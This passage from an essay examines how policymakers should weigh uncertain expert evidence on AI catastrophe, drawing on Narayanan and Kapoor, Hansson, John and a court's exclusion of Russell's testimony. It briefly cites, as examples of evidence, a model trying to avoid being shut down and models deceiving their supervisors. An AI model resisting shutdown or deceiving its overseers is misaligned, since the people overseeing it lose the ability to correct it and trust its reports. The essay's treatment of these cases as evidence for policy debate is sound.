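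A forecast can rest on the forecaster's judgment alone. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and a quarter of them put it at 12 percent or more. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them put it very close to zero. Few people changed their minds, and the reasons participants gave for their estimates were mostly informal speculation.

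Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can tell which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a rival does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If they forecast different events, then under a common scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the rival is worse. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because if both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so to which the rival answered "1 percent" would matter. Their main point still holds, though, because even a forecaster with a perfect record on those questions would never have been tested on an extinction.

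They suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some may also use a high estimate to signal commitment to the cause.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, the host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something given the evidence, so they can assign one to an event that has never happened. This criticism mostly fails to address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They largely agree that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments using these particular estimates of AI doom.

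Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. An automatic summary posted with her essay gives accountability as one reason, because people can use numbers to see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. This is an advantage over vague warnings, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. But people can check a forecaster's accuracy this way only for events that happen often enough to score the forecasts.

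A reader commenting on the original essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so sure that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer part of this in a footnote, where they place the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle about what governments owe their citizens, but someone could say just as fairly that a company owes a justification to the people it exposes to a risk. Hansson similarly writes that risks do not just exist but are "taken, run, or imposed". Anyone who puts the burden on the company can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the forecasts and still want the restriction.

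The assumptions behind estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are often unclear. An expert who puts the chance at 5 percent may already be counting on governments to regulate AI. An official deciding whether to regulate needs to know the chance if she does not, which could be much higher.

The disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the tournament's median forecasts imply that both groups should support the reporting rule and oppose the ban. They should disagree only about the $10 billion measure, which was worth its cost if the probability was above 1 percent. The example is invented and the forecasts cover only extinction, so this doesn't prove that a reporting rule is wise, but it does show that a legislature can sometimes choose sensibly without deciding which experts are right.

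Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. They keep to this view in a later essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not try to put probabilities on their own predictions there, and they call for governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes risk research and monitoring systems as central to the plan.

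Some of their opponents agree with much of it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) is a joint statement with people behind a well-known scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans. It reports substantial agreement on near-term policy priorities, despite fundamental disagreement about the long term.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the legislator's. It shows only that policymakers should not justify a costly restriction by citing an extinction probability that nobody can explain. It does not count against the experiments, the incidents or the arguments about how a catastrophe could happen, and both writers accept that past technologies and disasters can teach qualitative lessons about AI.

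### From data to a decision

The fourth premise is that policymakers should give unreliable testimony no weight. Hansson's *Values in pure and applied science* (2007) explains why they may sometimes act on evidence that scientists have not yet accepted. Hansson calls the body of accepted science the corpus. It consists roughly of the statements that a sufficiently detailed textbook could make without reservation. Scientists admit a claim to the corpus only when the evidence for it is strong, and the person who makes the claim has to supply that evidence. Otherwise, scientists would waste years building on mistakes.

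Policymakers should usually rely on the corpus, because its claims have met a standard strict enough for almost any purpose. But they can also base decisions directly on the data. Hansson's example is a preservative in baby food. Some studies suggest that it disturbs the production of growth hormone, and most scientists think it probably does, but the question is still open. The claim can't go into a textbook yet, but a food company or government agency would be right to stop using the preservative. Similarly, a government should evacuate the area around a volcano when there are strong signs of an eruption, even if geologists still disagree about them.

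A policymaker who takes the direct route should use the same evidence that scientists use and judge its strength as they do. Her values should affect only how strong the evidence has to be before she acts. She may decide that a 20 percent chance of harm is enough to take a preservative out of baby food, but she may not call it an 80 percent chance just because babies are involved.

Hansson contrasts this with the demand that governments act only on "sound science", meaning fully established facts. He observes that nobody applies this demand to every policy, and that leaders who insist on it for the environment tend to forget it when national security is at stake. His example is the evidence on which the American president decided in 2003 to act as if Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The example illustrates the inconsistency well, but it also shows the danger of the direct route, since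 Iraq had no such weapons and the war killed a very large number of people.

In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), Hansson names two common mistakes. The proof-seeking fallacy is to conclude that no one should act against a danger because no one has proved that the danger exists. The delay fallacy is to conclude that a decision should wait because people will know more later. They nearly always will, so that argument could postpone any decision forever.

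Hansson's account applies to AI, but with one difficulty. He meant the direct route to supplement the corpus of settled science. An official worried about a preservative can rely on settled biology for everything except the disputed effect, but there is hardly any settled science about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Almost all the evidence would have to take the direct route, so policymakers would have less to check it against.

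The account also doesn't make the borrowed probabilities more reliable. A lower standard lets a policymaker act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't strengthen that evidence.

Testimony deserves no weight if the expert would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. A survey of AI researchers' fears comes fairly close to that if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people enter the field because they already think the technology is immensely powerful. An experiment that could have turned out either way is more informative. For example, if a model that researchers expected to obey tries to avoid being shut down, an official has learned something, although she may not know how much. For unreliable testimony between these extremes, the right response is usually to give it a little weight and look for better evidence.

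### Advice in public

Experts who give advice on incomplete evidence face a problem because many people with different needs may hear them. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2014), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John considers what scientists should say about neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm wild bees. He accepts Rudner's argument for a scientist who advises one agency: if losing the bees would be worse than a needless ban, she can warn the agency before she is certain.

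A scientist who publishes a paper doesn't know who will read it or what they will do with it, so she can't adjust her standard of evidence to what each reader stands to lose. John argues that public scientific claims should therefore meet a fixed, high standard, so that a farmer, a beekeeper and a minister in another country can all rely on them, whatever their stakes. If scientists lowered the standard whenever they thought a danger was serious, readers would have to investigate every claim before using it.

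One drawback of high standards of evidence is that people mistake scientists' caution for reassurance. In 2013 Lord de Mauley, a British environment minister, said his government had voted against a European ban on neonicotinoid insecticides because "our scientific evidence doesn't support it". John thinks de Mauley was probably confusing a lack of proof that the insecticides were harmful with a lack of enough evidence to justify a ban. A policymaker who dismisses AI catastrophe because a court excluded testimony about it makes much the same mistake.

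John concludes that scientists sometimes have a duty to speak out about dangers they have not established. But people trust scientists because their public claims usually meet a high standard, so a scientist who makes a weaker claim may be trusted more than the evidence warrants. John compares this to "passing off", the legal term for selling goods under someone else's name.

An AI researcher who testifies to a legislature is in an awkward position because she is advising lawmakers on a particular decision in public. She can reduce confusion by saying which of her claims most of her colleagues accept and which are her own judgment. If she quotes a probability, she should say whose it is and how they arrived at it, or admit that she doesn't know. Russell came close to doing this in his deposition. The 2023 statement on extinction that he and Altman signed is too short to include these distinctions.

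In *The Politics of Certainty* (2019), John argues that policymakers should sometimes act on claims that scientists have not established, but that fairness may give them reasons to be very reluctant. Presumably people can more easily accept a burdensome rule if it depends on facts that any competent person would acknowledge. He suggests that policymakers could reserve precaution for major environmental or public health disasters. An AI catastrophe would be large enough to qualify. But anyone can claim that a disaster would be large, so the exception also needs to require some minimum of evidence. Otherwise it would cover every prediction of catastrophe, however poorly supported, and exclude only warnings of smaller harms.

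### Weak evidence on the other side

If policymakers may count weak evidence that AI is dangerous, they must also count weak evidence that it will cure diseases and that regulating it will do harm. This objection applies Steel's demand for consistency to AI's benefits as well, and it is correct but limited.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) sets out how to handle "mere possibility arguments", which draw a conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. Both sides used them in a debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Critics said it could lead to implants that control people's minds, and supporters said it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries. Such arguments are sometimes sensible. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head as a joke, it is enough to tell him that it could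 be loaded. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action could lead to a war by some chain of events.

Hansson proposes two tests. One is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, the technology behind mind-controlling implants might also let paralyzed people move again. The other is to ask whether the same effect could just as easily happen without the technology. Nearly any useful invention could widen the gap between rich and poor, so critics' fear that nanotechnology would do so is a poor reason to oppose it.

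A bare claim that AI could cause human extinction does badly on the first test, because AI could also prevent extinction, for example by helping scientists stop a pandemic. A more detailed claim does better. Evidence that models deceive the people who supervise them, for instance, is specific to AI and has no obvious counterpart that makes AI safer. The second test is a problem for restrictions on a single company or country, since a competitor might cause the same catastrophe, but it is less of a problem for measures that cover every company and country.

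Hansson's tests are equally demanding for arguments against regulation. The claim that safety rules will let a reckless rival take the lead is often a mere possibility too. Its supporters should explain which rule would slow a company down, by how much, and why the rival would be more dangerous. Someone who says that regulation will delay cures should be able to say which medical research depends on models the law would restrict.

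Weak evidence on both sides doesn't necessarily cancel out, because one side may be more plausible or involve higher stakes. Some measures also sacrifice very little of what the other side values. A duty to report dangerous incidents would hardly delay a cancer drug, while a ban on training new models might. The need to count weak evidence on both sides is therefore a serious objection to a ban based on speculation, but only a minor one to a rule that would replace some of the speculation with facts.

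### What an exclusion should change

A weaker version of the legislator's argument is sound. When a judge excludes a claim because nobody can show how the expert reached it, policymakers should not base a decision on that claim until somebody can. In Russell's case, this applies to the extinction probabilities, but not to the rest of his testimony or to the probability estimates of another expert who explains her premises and lets others criticize them. When a judge excludes a claim for any other reason, policymakers have to assess it for themselves.

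Legislators don't have to act on testimony about AI risk just because a court admits it, either. A judge can admit testimony without endorsing it, as Gonzalez Rogers did when she admitted Wazzan's damages estimate despite her doubts. She also let Russell tell the jury about substantial risks, but a legislature could accept all three of his admitted opinions and still not know whether a reporting rule, a licensing system or a ban would make a catastrophe less likely, or what any of them would cost.
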